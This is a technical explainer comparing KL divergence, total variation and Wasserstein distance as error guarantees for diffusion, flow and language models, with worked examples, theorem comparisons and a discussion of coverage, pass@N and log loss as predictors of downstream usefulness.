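# Wasserstein and KL guarantees for generative models: what each one promises and when to use it

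## The two measures of error and what a guarantee states

A generative model is a program that produces new items, such as images, molecules or passages of text, that resemble those in a dataset. A distribution assigns a probability to every event, such as a photograph showing a dog, and a sample is one item drawn according to those probabilities. An image is a list of pixel values, so a distribution over images is a distribution over points in a space with one dimension per value. If the distribution is smooth enough, it has a density, a function whose integral over a region gives the probability of that region. The data follow an unknown distribution P, called the target. The model's outputs follow another distribution, Q, and the purpose of training is to bring Q close to P.

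*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes diffusion models and flow models as the main ways to learn and sample high-dimensional distributions, from images and video to proteins. Both turn random noise into data in many small steps. A growing number of theorems bound the gap between P and Q for these models, most of them in either Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or Wasserstein distance. KL divergence compares the probabilities that P and Q assign. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A model can do very well by one measure and very badly by the other.

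### KL divergence, total variation and Wasserstein distance

Let p and q be the densities of P and Q. The forward KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx .$$

It is the average, over the data, of the log of the ratio between the density of an item under P and its density under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of 1 nat means that a data item is, in the geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under P as under Q. The reverse KL divergence takes the average over the model's outputs instead:

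$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx .$$

For distributions over a finite list of outcomes, sums replace the integrals. Both quantities are zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, but they usually differ, and either can be infinite, as Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) note in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, interprets forward KL as the extra length per item when the data is compressed with a code built for Q.

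Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event A:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

Total variation lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.05 means that the probability of any event under Q is off by at most five percentage points.

Wasserstein distance needs one further idea. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X alone follows P and Y alone follows Q. One can think of it as a plan that matches each data item with a model output. Many plans exist for the same P and Q, and the Wasserstein distances take the cheapest:

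$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|,\qquad W_2(P,Q)=\Big(\inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings. W1 is the smallest possible average distance within pairs, and W2 is the smallest possible root mean squared distance. Squaring gives long moves more weight, so W2 is never smaller than W1.

Suppose the data take the values 0 and 10, each half of the time, while the model produces 0 in 99% of cases and 10 in 1%. The optimal coupling pairs equal values where possible and pairs the remaining 49% of the data, all at 10, with outputs at 0.

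| Measure | One-line reading | Values 0 and 10 | Values 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | average log ratio over the data | 1.61 nats | 1.61 nats |
| Reverse KL | average log ratio over the model's outputs | 0.64 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Total variation | worst error in the probability of an event | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| W1 | average distance in the best pairing | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| W2 | root mean squared distance in the best pairing | 7.0 | 0.70 |

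The last column repeats the calculation with the outcome 10 relabelled as 1. Only the Wasserstein distances change, because the other three measures depend only on the probabilities. The two KL values differ because of the neglected outcome. Half of the data fall on it, so forward KL weights its large log ratio by one half, whereas reverse KL weights it by 1%. As the model's probability for that outcome approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats.

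*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) identifies total variation with W1 when the transport cost of a pair of points is 1 if they differ and 0 if they coincide. Total variation is therefore the smallest possible fraction of mismatched pairs when points from the two distributions are paired up. Ordinary W1 also accounts for how far apart the points in each pair are.

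Wasserstein distance and total variation are also distances in the strict sense. They are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from P to Q is at most the distance from P to any third distribution R plus the distance from R to Q. KL divergence has neither property, so you cannot bound it simply by inserting intermediate distributions and adding up the divergences between them.

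### Two Gaussians of equal width

Let P be a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and let Q have the same standard deviation but mean m. The log ratio of the two densities at a point x is $(m^2-2mx)/(2s^2)$. The average of x under P is zero, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\frac{m^2}{2s^2},$$

and the reverse divergence has the same value by symmetry. For the Wasserstein distance, pair each sample of P with the same sample shifted by m. Every pair then lies exactly m apart, so W2 is at most m. No coupling does better, because the average difference within pairs always equals the difference between the means. Hence W2 = m, whatever the width.

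With a shift of m = 0.01, the measures take these values:

| Standard deviation s | KL (nats) | Total variation | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 0.01 |

KL divergence measures the shift relative to the spread of the data, while Wasserstein distance measures it in the units of the data. At s = 1 the two curves almost coincide, and telling them apart would take tens of thousands of samples. At s = 0.001 the outputs are no farther from the data, but the shift is now ten standard deviations. The density of a typical data item is then e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times higher under P than under Q, so one sample is enough to tell which distribution it came from.

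Which answer is right depends on what the numbers represent and how precise they need to be. If they are positions in metres and an error of a centimetre doesn't matter, the KL of 50 nats is no cause for concern. If they are readings in metres from an instrument precise to a millimetre, the model is badly wrong, and the W2 of 0.01 looks harmless only because it is expressed in metres. In millimetres, W2 would be 10, while KL would stay the same. A published Wasserstein bound therefore means little until the reader knows the scale of the data.

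The two measures also scale differently with dimension. Suppose the data have d independent coordinates of width s and the model shifts each of them by m. Then KL is $d\,m^2/(2s^2)$ and W2 is $m\sqrt d$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and s = 1, going from one coordinate to all 3,072 raises KL from 0.00005 to 0.15 nats and W2 from 0.01 to 0.55. Many of the factors of d in KL theorems and of √d in Wasserstein theorems come from this scaling.

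### How diffusion and flow samplers work

A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys data. In the simplest version, which Beyler and Bach (2025) use in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, one takes a data item X and adds Gaussian noise of variance t to every coordinate:

$$X_t = X+\sqrt t\,Z .$$

The result has distribution $P_t$ and density $p_t$, and $P_0$ is the target $P$. At a large noise level $T$, the data have little effect and $P_T$ is close to a Gaussian with variance $T$, which is easy to sample. Generation runs this process backwards, from noise to data.

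The backward run needs the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. Lu derives a useful formula for it, known as Tweedie's identity. In the present notation,

$$\nabla\log p_t(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[X\mid X_t=x]-x}{t}.$$

The score at a noisy item x points towards the average of all the clean items that could have produced x. This is why a network can learn the score without access to $p_t$. We add noise to training items and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy item. The best possible prediction is the score up to a known factor.

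Write $\hat g_t(x)$ for the learned score. A diffusion sampler draws a starting point from a Gaussian with variance T and then repeats the step

$$x \leftarrow x+h\,\hat g_t(x)+\sqrt h\,\xi ,$$

where h is the amount by which the noise level falls and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. A flow sampler moves points along a velocity field and adds no noise on the way. With a learned score its step is

$$x \leftarrow x+\tfrac h2\,\hat g_t(x),$$

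and all its randomness comes from the starting point. Other flow models learn the velocity field directly. If the score were exact and the steps infinitely small, both samplers would pass through the same distributions $P_t$ on the way down and end at P.

Many papers use a slightly different noising process that also shrinks the data. This changes the formulas and the meaning of T but not the idea. For example, Arsenyan, Vardanyan and Dalalyan (2025), in *Assessing the quality of denoising diffusion models in Wasserstein distance*, multiply the data by $e^{-t}$ and add noise of variance $1-e^{-2t}$, so that the noised data approach a standard Gaussian as t grows. At t = 5, the data are scaled to less than 1% of their original value.

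Most samplers stop at a small noise level δ instead of running all the way to t = 0, so their target is the slightly blurred distribution $P_\delta$. They stop early because the score can change very sharply near zero noise. For example, if P is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation s, the score is $-x/(s^2+t)$, and each flow step of size h multiplies x by $1-h/(2(s^2+t))$. With s = 0.001 and h = 0.01, a sampler that reaches noise level 0.01 without error has points with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last step should reduce this to 0.001 but only halves it to 0.05, which leaves Q at a W2 distance of 0.049 and a forward KL of 3.4 nats from P. Smaller steps near the end would help, and so would stopping earlier.

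### The errors that a theorem adds up

This kind of sampler differs from the ideal backward process in four ways: it uses a learned score, takes a finite number of steps, starts from pure noise, and may stop early.

The learned score differs from the true one, and theorems usually take the size of this difference as given and include it in the final bound. Such a guarantee applies only to a sampler whose network has already reached a stated accuracy, and does not establish whether training will reach it. Some KL analyses also cover learning the score. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Fully Discrete Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, combines a theorem about learning the score from training samples with a theorem about the sampler.

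The finite step count causes the kind of error shown in the Gaussian example above, because the sampler holds the score fixed within each step while the true score keeps changing.

The starting noise is also wrong, because the sampler starts from a pure Gaussian while the ideal process would start from $P_T$, which still contains a trace of the data. Each data item x contributes to $P_T$ a Gaussian of variance T centred at x. By the two-Gaussian formula, its divergence from one centred at 0 is $\|x\|^2/(2T)$. Lu concludes that the KL error at the start is at most the average of $\|x\|^2/(2T)$ over the data. The error fades much faster when the noising process also shrinks the data. The bound in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) multiplies the initial divergence by $e^{-2T}$, which is about 0.00005 at T = 5.

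Early stopping leaves a gap between P and $P_\delta$. Pairing each data item with its own noised copy shows that this gap is at most $\sqrt{d\,\delta}$ in W2. For the 3,072-value image and δ = 0.0001, this bound is again 0.55, or 0.01 per pixel value. Beyler and Bach show that if the data already contain Gaussian noise of some fixed variance, the sampler does not need early stopping and this term disappears.

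KL and Wasserstein theorems combine these errors differently. Beyler and Bach bound W2(P, Q), the distance to the data distribution itself, by a sum of four terms, one for each source of error. Lu bounds KL($P_\delta$‖Q) by a sum of three terms and handles early stopping separately in W2, because for many kinds of data no finite KL bound holds between P itself and a sampler's output. A reader who finds a KL bound for a sampler with early stopping should therefore check whether its first argument is P or, as is often the case, the blurred distribution $P_\delta$.

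### The form of a guarantee

Nearly all the results have the form "under assumptions A, the error in measure D is at most ε after N steps." Lu writes that "there is no single best choice of D."

A theorem by Chen and colleagues from 2023, which Mirafzali and Marinescu restate, is a convenient specimen. It assumes that the scores are Lipschitz functions with constant L, meaning that they change by at most L times the distance moved, that the data have a finite second moment $m_2^2$ (the average squared length of an item), and that the learned score has a root mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$ over the noised data. With γ for the standard Gaussian, and up to a constant factor, the conclusion is

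$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\lesssim e^{-T}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|\gamma)}+\big(L\sqrt{dh}+L\,m_2h\big)\sqrt T+\varepsilon_{\text{score}}\sqrt T .$$

The terms come from the starting noise, the finite steps and the learned score. There is no early-stopping term because the Lipschitz assumption makes early stopping unnecessary. A T of logarithmic size is enough to make the starting term smaller than ε. The main step-size term then falls below ε once h is about $\varepsilon^2/(L^2dT)$. Dividing T by h gives the number of steps N, which is of order $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The network's score error must also be at most about $\varepsilon/\sqrt T$, and taking more steps cannot compensate for a larger error.

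Mirafzali and Marinescu also report a KL theorem by Benton and colleagues (2024), and Arsenyan and colleagues prove a comparable statement in W2. Side by side, with logarithmic factors in d and ε left out:

| Theorem | Error bound | Assumptions about the data | Score error | Steps N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | TV ≤ ε | Lipschitz scores, finite second moment | averaged over noised data | L²d/ε² |
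| Benton and colleagues | KL ≤ ε², for the blurred target | finite second moment | averaged over noised data | d log²(1/δ)/ε² |
| Arsenyan and colleagues | W2 ≤ ε | for example, bounded data whose log density curves upwards by at most a fixed amount | bounded at every point | √d/ε |

The step counts in the last column are not directly comparable, because ε is a probability in the top row, the square root of a number of nats in the middle row and a length in the bottom row. For a fixed accuracy m per coordinate, the W2 target is ε = m√d and the step count becomes 1/m, which does not depend on the dimension. The assumptions differ too. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) reports that, in general, recent KL bounds need only mild conditions on the data, while Wasserstein bounds require conditions such as bounded support, log-concavity or a regular score.

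The conclusions a reader can draw from ε depend on the choice of D. Two sequences of distributions from *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) show how much those conclusions can differ.

Suppose the data always equal 0, and the model outputs n with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. At n = 1,000, the total variation is 0.001 and the forward KL is 0.001 nats. Both go to zero as n grows, but the model's average output stays at 1 instead of 0, W1 stays at 1, and W2 grows like √n. A guarantee in forward KL or total variation therefore limits how often the model goes wrong but not by how much. Beyler and Bach argue for Wasserstein distance on the grounds that KL and total variation cannot distinguish an output slightly outside the range of the data from one far away.

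Now suppose the data are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the model has the rapidly oscillating density 1 + sin(2πnx). Turning the data distribution into the model's only requires moving probability from each trough to the neighbouring peak, so W1 is 1/(2πn), or 0.00016 at n = 1,000. The forward KL and the total variation stay at 0.69 nats and 0.32 for every n. A sample lands where the sine is positive with probability 50% under the data and 82% under the model. No Wasserstein guarantee rules out such a gap, however small its ε.

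## When the model must assign probabilities

Some applications need a generative model's probabilities rather than its samples. A compression program converts probabilities into code lengths. A program that restores the missing part of a photograph compares the probabilities of possible completions. Language models are the largest case, since developers train them to give a high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Forward KL is the natural measure for these applications because it is exactly the part of the expected training loss that a better model can remove.

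### Log loss and code length

The log loss of a model on an item x is −log q(x). Averaging over the data and inserting p(x) into the logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log q(X)]=\mathbb{E}_P[-\log p(X)]+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\log\frac{p(X)}{q(X)}\Big]=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q).$$

The first term, H(P), is the entropy of the data and does not depend on the model, so the model with the lowest expected log loss also has the lowest forward KL. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such models, chooses the model that gives the training items the highest joint probability, which is also the model with the lowest average log loss on the training set. With enough data, it minimises forward KL. H(P) is usually unknown, so a model's log loss alone is not enough to calculate its KL, but the difference between two models' expected log losses equals the difference between their KLs.

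This only works for models whose probabilities we can compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (Yang, 2022) sets out the training objectives of the main families. An autoregressive model writes the probability of a sequence as a product of next-token probabilities, so its log loss is a sum over tokens. A normalizing flow sends Gaussian noise through an invertible map, and the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the result. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a second network that learns to recognise its outputs, but neither network gives a density.

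Log loss also has a concrete meaning for discrete data. A good lossless compressor spends about −log₂ q(x) bits on item x, so its average code length is the log loss in bits. The entropy is the shortest average that any code can reach, which leaves the KL as the extra length that Lu describes for a code built for Q. Take the earlier example in which the data are 0 or 10 with equal probability and the model gives them 99% and 1%. The ideal code uses 1 bit per item. The code built on the model uses 0.01 bits for a 0 and 6.64 bits for a 10, or 3.33 bits on average. The excess of 2.33 bits is the forward KL of 1.61 nats in other units. (Fractions of a bit are possible because the compressor encodes many items together.)

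Forward KL suits compression because it puts an unlimited penalty on neglected outcomes, and a compressor has no code for an item to which its model gives zero probability. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) illustrate the effect of this penalty in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* by fitting a single round Gaussian to data with several clusters. The fit that minimises forward KL covers all the data but also puts a lot of probability on the empty space between clusters. Two other criteria, one of them related to adversarial training, produce a Gaussian that describes one cluster well and misses the rest. The broad fit is better for compression, even though many of its samples look like nothing in the data.

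### From one token to a whole sequence

For a sequence of H tokens, the logarithm turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, and the KL splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid Y_{<h})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid Y_{<h})\big)\Big].$$

Here $Y_{<h}$ is the sequence of tokens before position $h$, drawn from the data. This chain rule is an equality, so the total error is exactly the sum of the small errors at each token.

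A KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token sequence. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, then allows a total variation of up to 0.71. At 2,000 tokens the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. For this bound to guarantee that the model's probability for every event in a 1,000-token text is within five percentage points of the true probability, the divergence would have to be at most 0.000005 nats per token.

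The weak bound mostly reflects what can actually go wrong. Suppose a model is perfect except that at every step, with probability 0.001, it emits a token that never occurs in the data. It gives each genuine token 0.999 times the correct probability, so its KL is −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per token. The chance of at least one such error in 1,000 tokens is 63%. The same KL could also come from slightly wrong preferences between synonyms, which no reader would notice.

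Huang, Berard and colleagues (2018) raise a related worry in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*. During training, the model predicts each token from real preceding text, but in use it continues its own text, so its errors may accumulate in a way that training ignores. The chain rule partly answers this worry because the per-token KL terms sum to the KL between distributions of complete sequences. A bound on that sum therefore also covers text the model generates from its own earlier tokens, and the accumulation appears in the bound as the factor H.

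### What a statistical test can detect

KL also measures how easily a test can distinguish the model from the data. Suppose an auditor receives n independent items, either all from the data distribution P or all from the model Q, and must decide which. Among tests that mistake data for model outputs with probability below a fixed level, such as 5%, the best one mistakes model outputs for data with a probability that shrinks roughly like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ as n grows, by Stein's lemma from information theory.

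At a KL of 0.01 nats, this expression falls to 1% at about 460 samples. But the lemma fixes only the exponent, and at moderate n the true miss rate can be several times higher. For two Gaussians of equal width, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. The best test with a 5% false-alarm rate then misses about 8% of the time at 460 samples and needs about 790 samples to reduce that to 1%.

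Pinsker's inequality limits how well any test can distinguish small samples of model outputs from real data. The KL between two sets of n independent items is n times the KL for one item, so at 0.01 nats per item, the total variation between sets of eight is at most 0.2. No test on eight items can therefore have a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. This includes tests nobody has thought of yet, so a small KL is valuable when the outputs must withstand scrutiny by an unknown party.

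A small Wasserstein distance offers no such protection. Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model draws from the same distribution but rounds each value down to a multiple of 1/256. Pairing each value with its rounded version shows that W1 is 1/512, or about 0.002. Yet multiplying a single value by 256 is enough to tell the two distributions apart. The result is always a whole number for the model and almost never for the data, so total variation is 1 and KL is infinite. Anyone who only displays the values on a screen can ignore the difference, but a compressor built on the rounded model could not store the original data.

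The reverse mismatch is common in practice, because digital images store each pixel value as one of 256 integers while many models assign a continuous density. As Theis and colleagues point out, such a model can then reach an arbitrarily good log loss. It need only put a narrow spike of density on each integer, and every tenfold narrowing of the spikes improves the log loss by 2.3 nats per pixel value, although the model has learned nothing new about images. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value before training and testing. The spikes then lose their advantage. Moreover, if Q(x) is the integral of the density over the unit cube above the integer image x, Jensen's inequality gives

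$$\mathbb{E}\,\log q(x+u)\le \log Q(x),$$

where u is the added noise. The log loss on noisy images is thus an upper bound on the log loss of a proper discrete model, and hence on a code length for the original files.

### A good log loss with terrible samples

The best-known objection to judging generative models by KL comes from the same paper by Theis and colleagues. Take a good density model p for images and mix it with a useless one r, such as white noise, in the proportions 1 to 99. For any image x,

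$$\log\big(0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,r(x)\big)\ge \log p(x)-\log 100 .$$

A mixture that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99% has a log loss at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. Researchers usually report image models in bits per dimension, which is the log loss in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the increase is at most about 0.002 bits per dimension. Differences between models on such images can run to thousands of nats, so the mixture would still outrank most competing models.

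If r reproduces memorised training images instead of noise, the mixture generates convincing pictures 99% of the time, and its log loss again rises by at most 4.61 nats. A model that only reproduces training images with imperceptible noise has excellent samples but a very poor log loss on new images. In high dimensions, then, how good the samples look is nearly independent of the log loss.

This is a strong argument against choosing an image generator by bits per dimension. It is much weaker as an argument against KL for density tasks, and Theis and colleagues themselves supply the reply. Suppose someone uses the mixture to classify an image or fill in missing pixels. Given the observed image x, Bayes' rule weights the two components by how well each explains it, and the good component receives the weight

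$$\alpha=\frac{0.01\,p(x)}{0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,r(x)} .$$

If p gives a real photograph a log density 1,000 nats higher than noise does, the prior odds of 99 to 1 against p are negligible, so α is practically 1 and the mixture gives practically the same answers as p. In compression, the mixture needs fewer than seven extra bits per image. For these tasks the mixture is almost as good as p, and KL ranks it correctly.

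The example also does not contradict a guarantee that KL itself is small. If a share w of the model's outputs lies where the data never fall, the forward KL is at least −log(1−w). A bound of 0.01 nats per image therefore limits such outputs to about 1%, while a bound of 4.61 nats permits 99%. Dividing by 3,072 is misleading because it makes a large divergence look tiny. A reader who finds a KL bound per pixel or per token should multiply it by the number of pixels or tokens before drawing conclusions about samples.

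Huang and colleagues object more broadly that KL cannot take the final task into account, whereas the user of a Wasserstein distance can choose the distance between items to suit the task. This choice is useful when some errors are worse than others, but in compression only the length of the file matters.

### Coverage and repeated sampling

Developers first train language models on log loss and then adapt them, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training reinforces those that earn a reward. For these models, log loss matters mostly as a predictor of how well the later stage will go.

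Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different predictor. Let x be a prompt and y a complete response drawn from the data. The coverage profile at level N is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the probability that a data response is at least N times less likely under the model than it should be. Lower values are better. Forward KL is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio, and the coverage profile describes the tail of the same quantity.

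The tail matters because of repeated sampling. In Best-of-N sampling, a model produces N responses and a checker keeps the best one. If the data would readily produce a good response but the model makes it 50 times too rare, a hundred samples will still tend to include it, but they won't if the model makes it a million times too rare. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary for Best-of-N to succeed, assuming that the data contain good responses. For tasks with a right answer, the success rate of Best-of-N is pass@N, the probability that at least one of N responses is correct.

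A small KL implies good coverage, but only weakly:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}{\log(N/e)} .$$

With a KL of 1 nat and N = 1,000, at most 17% of the data lie in the badly covered tail. A KL of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens, and N must then be about 10⁴⁴ to lower the bound to 10%. Such KL values are hard to avoid with long sequences. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models in which, for any method of estimation from n training sequences of length H, some data distribution in the family leads to a KL of at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter.

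They use a coin to show why coverage can remain good even when the KL is infinite. Suppose a rare outcome has probability 0.001 and the training set holds 500 items. There is a 61% chance that the training set doesn't contain the outcome, in which case maximum likelihood assigns it probability zero and the KL is infinite. But this affects only 0.1% of the data, so Cov_N is 0.001 at every level.

The main theorem extends this to general models. Suppose that P belongs to the class of candidate models, that maximum likelihood selects from this class using n training items, and that N is at least 8. Then, up to constant factors and with probability at least 1 − δ,

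$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\Big\{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\Big\}+\frac{\log\mathcal N(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The covering number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ measures the richness of the class. It is the number of reference models needed for every candidate to lie within ε of one of them in log probability, for all prompts and responses. The constant c is fixed. The expression in braces resembles the usual error rate for learning a distribution, and dividing it by log N makes the far tail improve faster. The last term accounts for rare items missing from the training set. Sequence length can affect the bound only through the covering number. For a simple autoregressive class with d parameters, this dependence is logarithmic, and the bound is of order d/n up to logarithmic factors.

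In the proof, a candidate that covers the data badly has many training items in its tail, and each lowers its log-likelihood by about log N relative to the true distribution. The candidate cannot offset this loss on other items, because the ratio q/p averages at most 1 over the data, so large gains are rare. The true distribution is also a candidate, so maximum likelihood would have ranked it higher. The proof needs only this one-sided comparison and does not have to bound the largest possible ratio, the quantity that makes KL bounds grow with length.

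The theorem assumes an exact maximiser of the likelihood. Chen and colleagues show that the dependence on length can return with plain stochastic gradient descent and one pass over the data, and that normalising the gradients removes it in the linear models they study.

Their experiments use small transformers that learn to find paths through layered graphs. In one task, the data follow one rule for choosing among four valid paths in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%, and the model cannot determine which rule applies. During fine-tuning, KL kept falling, while coverage improved at first and then deteriorated as the model increasingly favoured the majority rule. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did. In a second experiment, the paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate steps. The final KL grew in proportion to path length, while coverage did not change.

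A simple calculation shows how log loss and pass@N can diverge. Suppose the correct answer is A for 90% of prompts and B for the rest, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

| Model's probabilities for A and B | KL (nats) | Cov₅ | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 94% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 97% |

The upper model has the lowest KL it can achieve and does much better with a single attempt. The lower model does better with five attempts because it gives every correct answer at least half its true probability.

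Nobody can compute the coverage profile of a real language model directly, because p is unknown. Chen and colleagues instead propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model). It compares each checkpoint with every rival, counting the held-out responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability as the checkpoint does. It then selects the checkpoint whose largest count is smallest. On the graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints with a higher pass@N than selection by KL did.

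### Log loss as a predictor of later usefulness

Evidence from larger models supports the link between coverage and reinforcement learning. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) change supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers, to skip the examples whose loss has already dropped the most. On a graph task, standard training reached the best log loss and pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters had much better pass@8. The authors then fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on mathematics and code. Pass@16 rose in 15 of 18 combinations of training set and benchmark, while changes in pass@1 were mixed.

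Reinforcement learning from the filtered checkpoints gave a higher final pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the filtered model rose from 51.4% to 73.5%, while the standard model rose from 53.0% to 69.6%. These are modest gains on a single base model, but the reversal is hard to explain if single-attempt accuracy is what prepares a model for further training.

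*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that continued fine-tuning on log loss makes a model overconfident and lowers pass@N for large N, because further attempts repeat the same wrong answers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models rewarded only for complete success failed to learn a behaviour at all if they almost never produced it before reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports that later checkpoints in robot control succeed more often on average but have lower pass@k at large k. When answers can be checked automatically, pass@k is therefore a better basis than log loss for choosing a starting checkpoint, with k set to roughly the number of attempts that reinforcement learning will make.

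Log loss has a stronger record for comparing models before any further training. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined more than 6,000 checkpoints that differed in size, architecture, tokenizer and training settings. Models with the same pretraining data and training loss also had closely matched losses on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Switching from a transformer to Mamba, a quite different architecture, made little difference to this relation, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the relation the perplexity-capability correspondence and use it to draw conclusions from models with as few as four million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the log loss per token.

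The condition about data follows from the definition of KL, because log loss measures divergence from whatever distribution supplied the test text, and that distribution need not resemble the eventual task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that switching the validation corpus from web text to code could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better for a question-answering task. They also re-examined 46 benchmark tasks, and performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that, when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed, the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget.

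Even with the data held fixed, lower pretraining loss does not always mean better performance after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and compared models before and after fine-tuning. Lower pretraining loss usually came with better reasoning accuracy after fine-tuning, but three of the five groups of models contained exceptions. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), very long pretraining can make a model less adaptable, especially when the later task differs from the pretraining task.

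Log loss also combines correctness with confidence, as Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% confident has a log loss of 0.47 nats. A model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has a log loss of 0.42 nats, so choosing by log loss favors the less accurate model. That is the right choice for someone who needs probabilities, because the first model is badly overconfident, but the wrong one for someone who uses only the top answer.

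Veličković and colleagues also prove, for a broad class of transformers, that a model which copies some arbitrarily long string of bits with near-certainty must fail to copy other long strings on which its log loss per token is close to zero. A typical case is a string of zeros that ends in a single 1. The model gets the last bit wrong, but this barely changes an average taken over thousands of easy bits. The error is visible in the chain rule's sum, where a bit to which the model assigns less probability than its alternative always adds at least log 2, or 0.69 nats. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the detail that averaging discards, predicting a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its past accuracy. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard logistic scaling law.

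## When averages, costs or event probabilities must be right

Generated data often replace real data in a calculation. An insurer averages the damage that a formula predicts for thousands of simulated floods, and an engineer counts how many simulated loads exceed the strength of a beam. Both users need the average of some function f over the generated data, and want to know how far it can be from the average over the real data. The probability of an event is such an average, with f equal to 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Which guarantee helps depends on how steeply f changes and how widely its values range.

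### Which functions each measure controls

Let f be a Lipschitz function with constant L, and let (X, Y) be any coupling of P and Q. Then

$$|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f|\le \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-f(Y)|\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\| .$$

The cheapest coupling turns the right-hand side into L·W1. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that no smaller number would do for all such functions at once:

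$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\big).$$

If damage rises by at most 2 million euros per metre of water and W1 is 0.01 metres, the average simulated damage is within 20,000 euros of the true average. This holds for every damage formula with that maximum slope, including any the insurer writes later.

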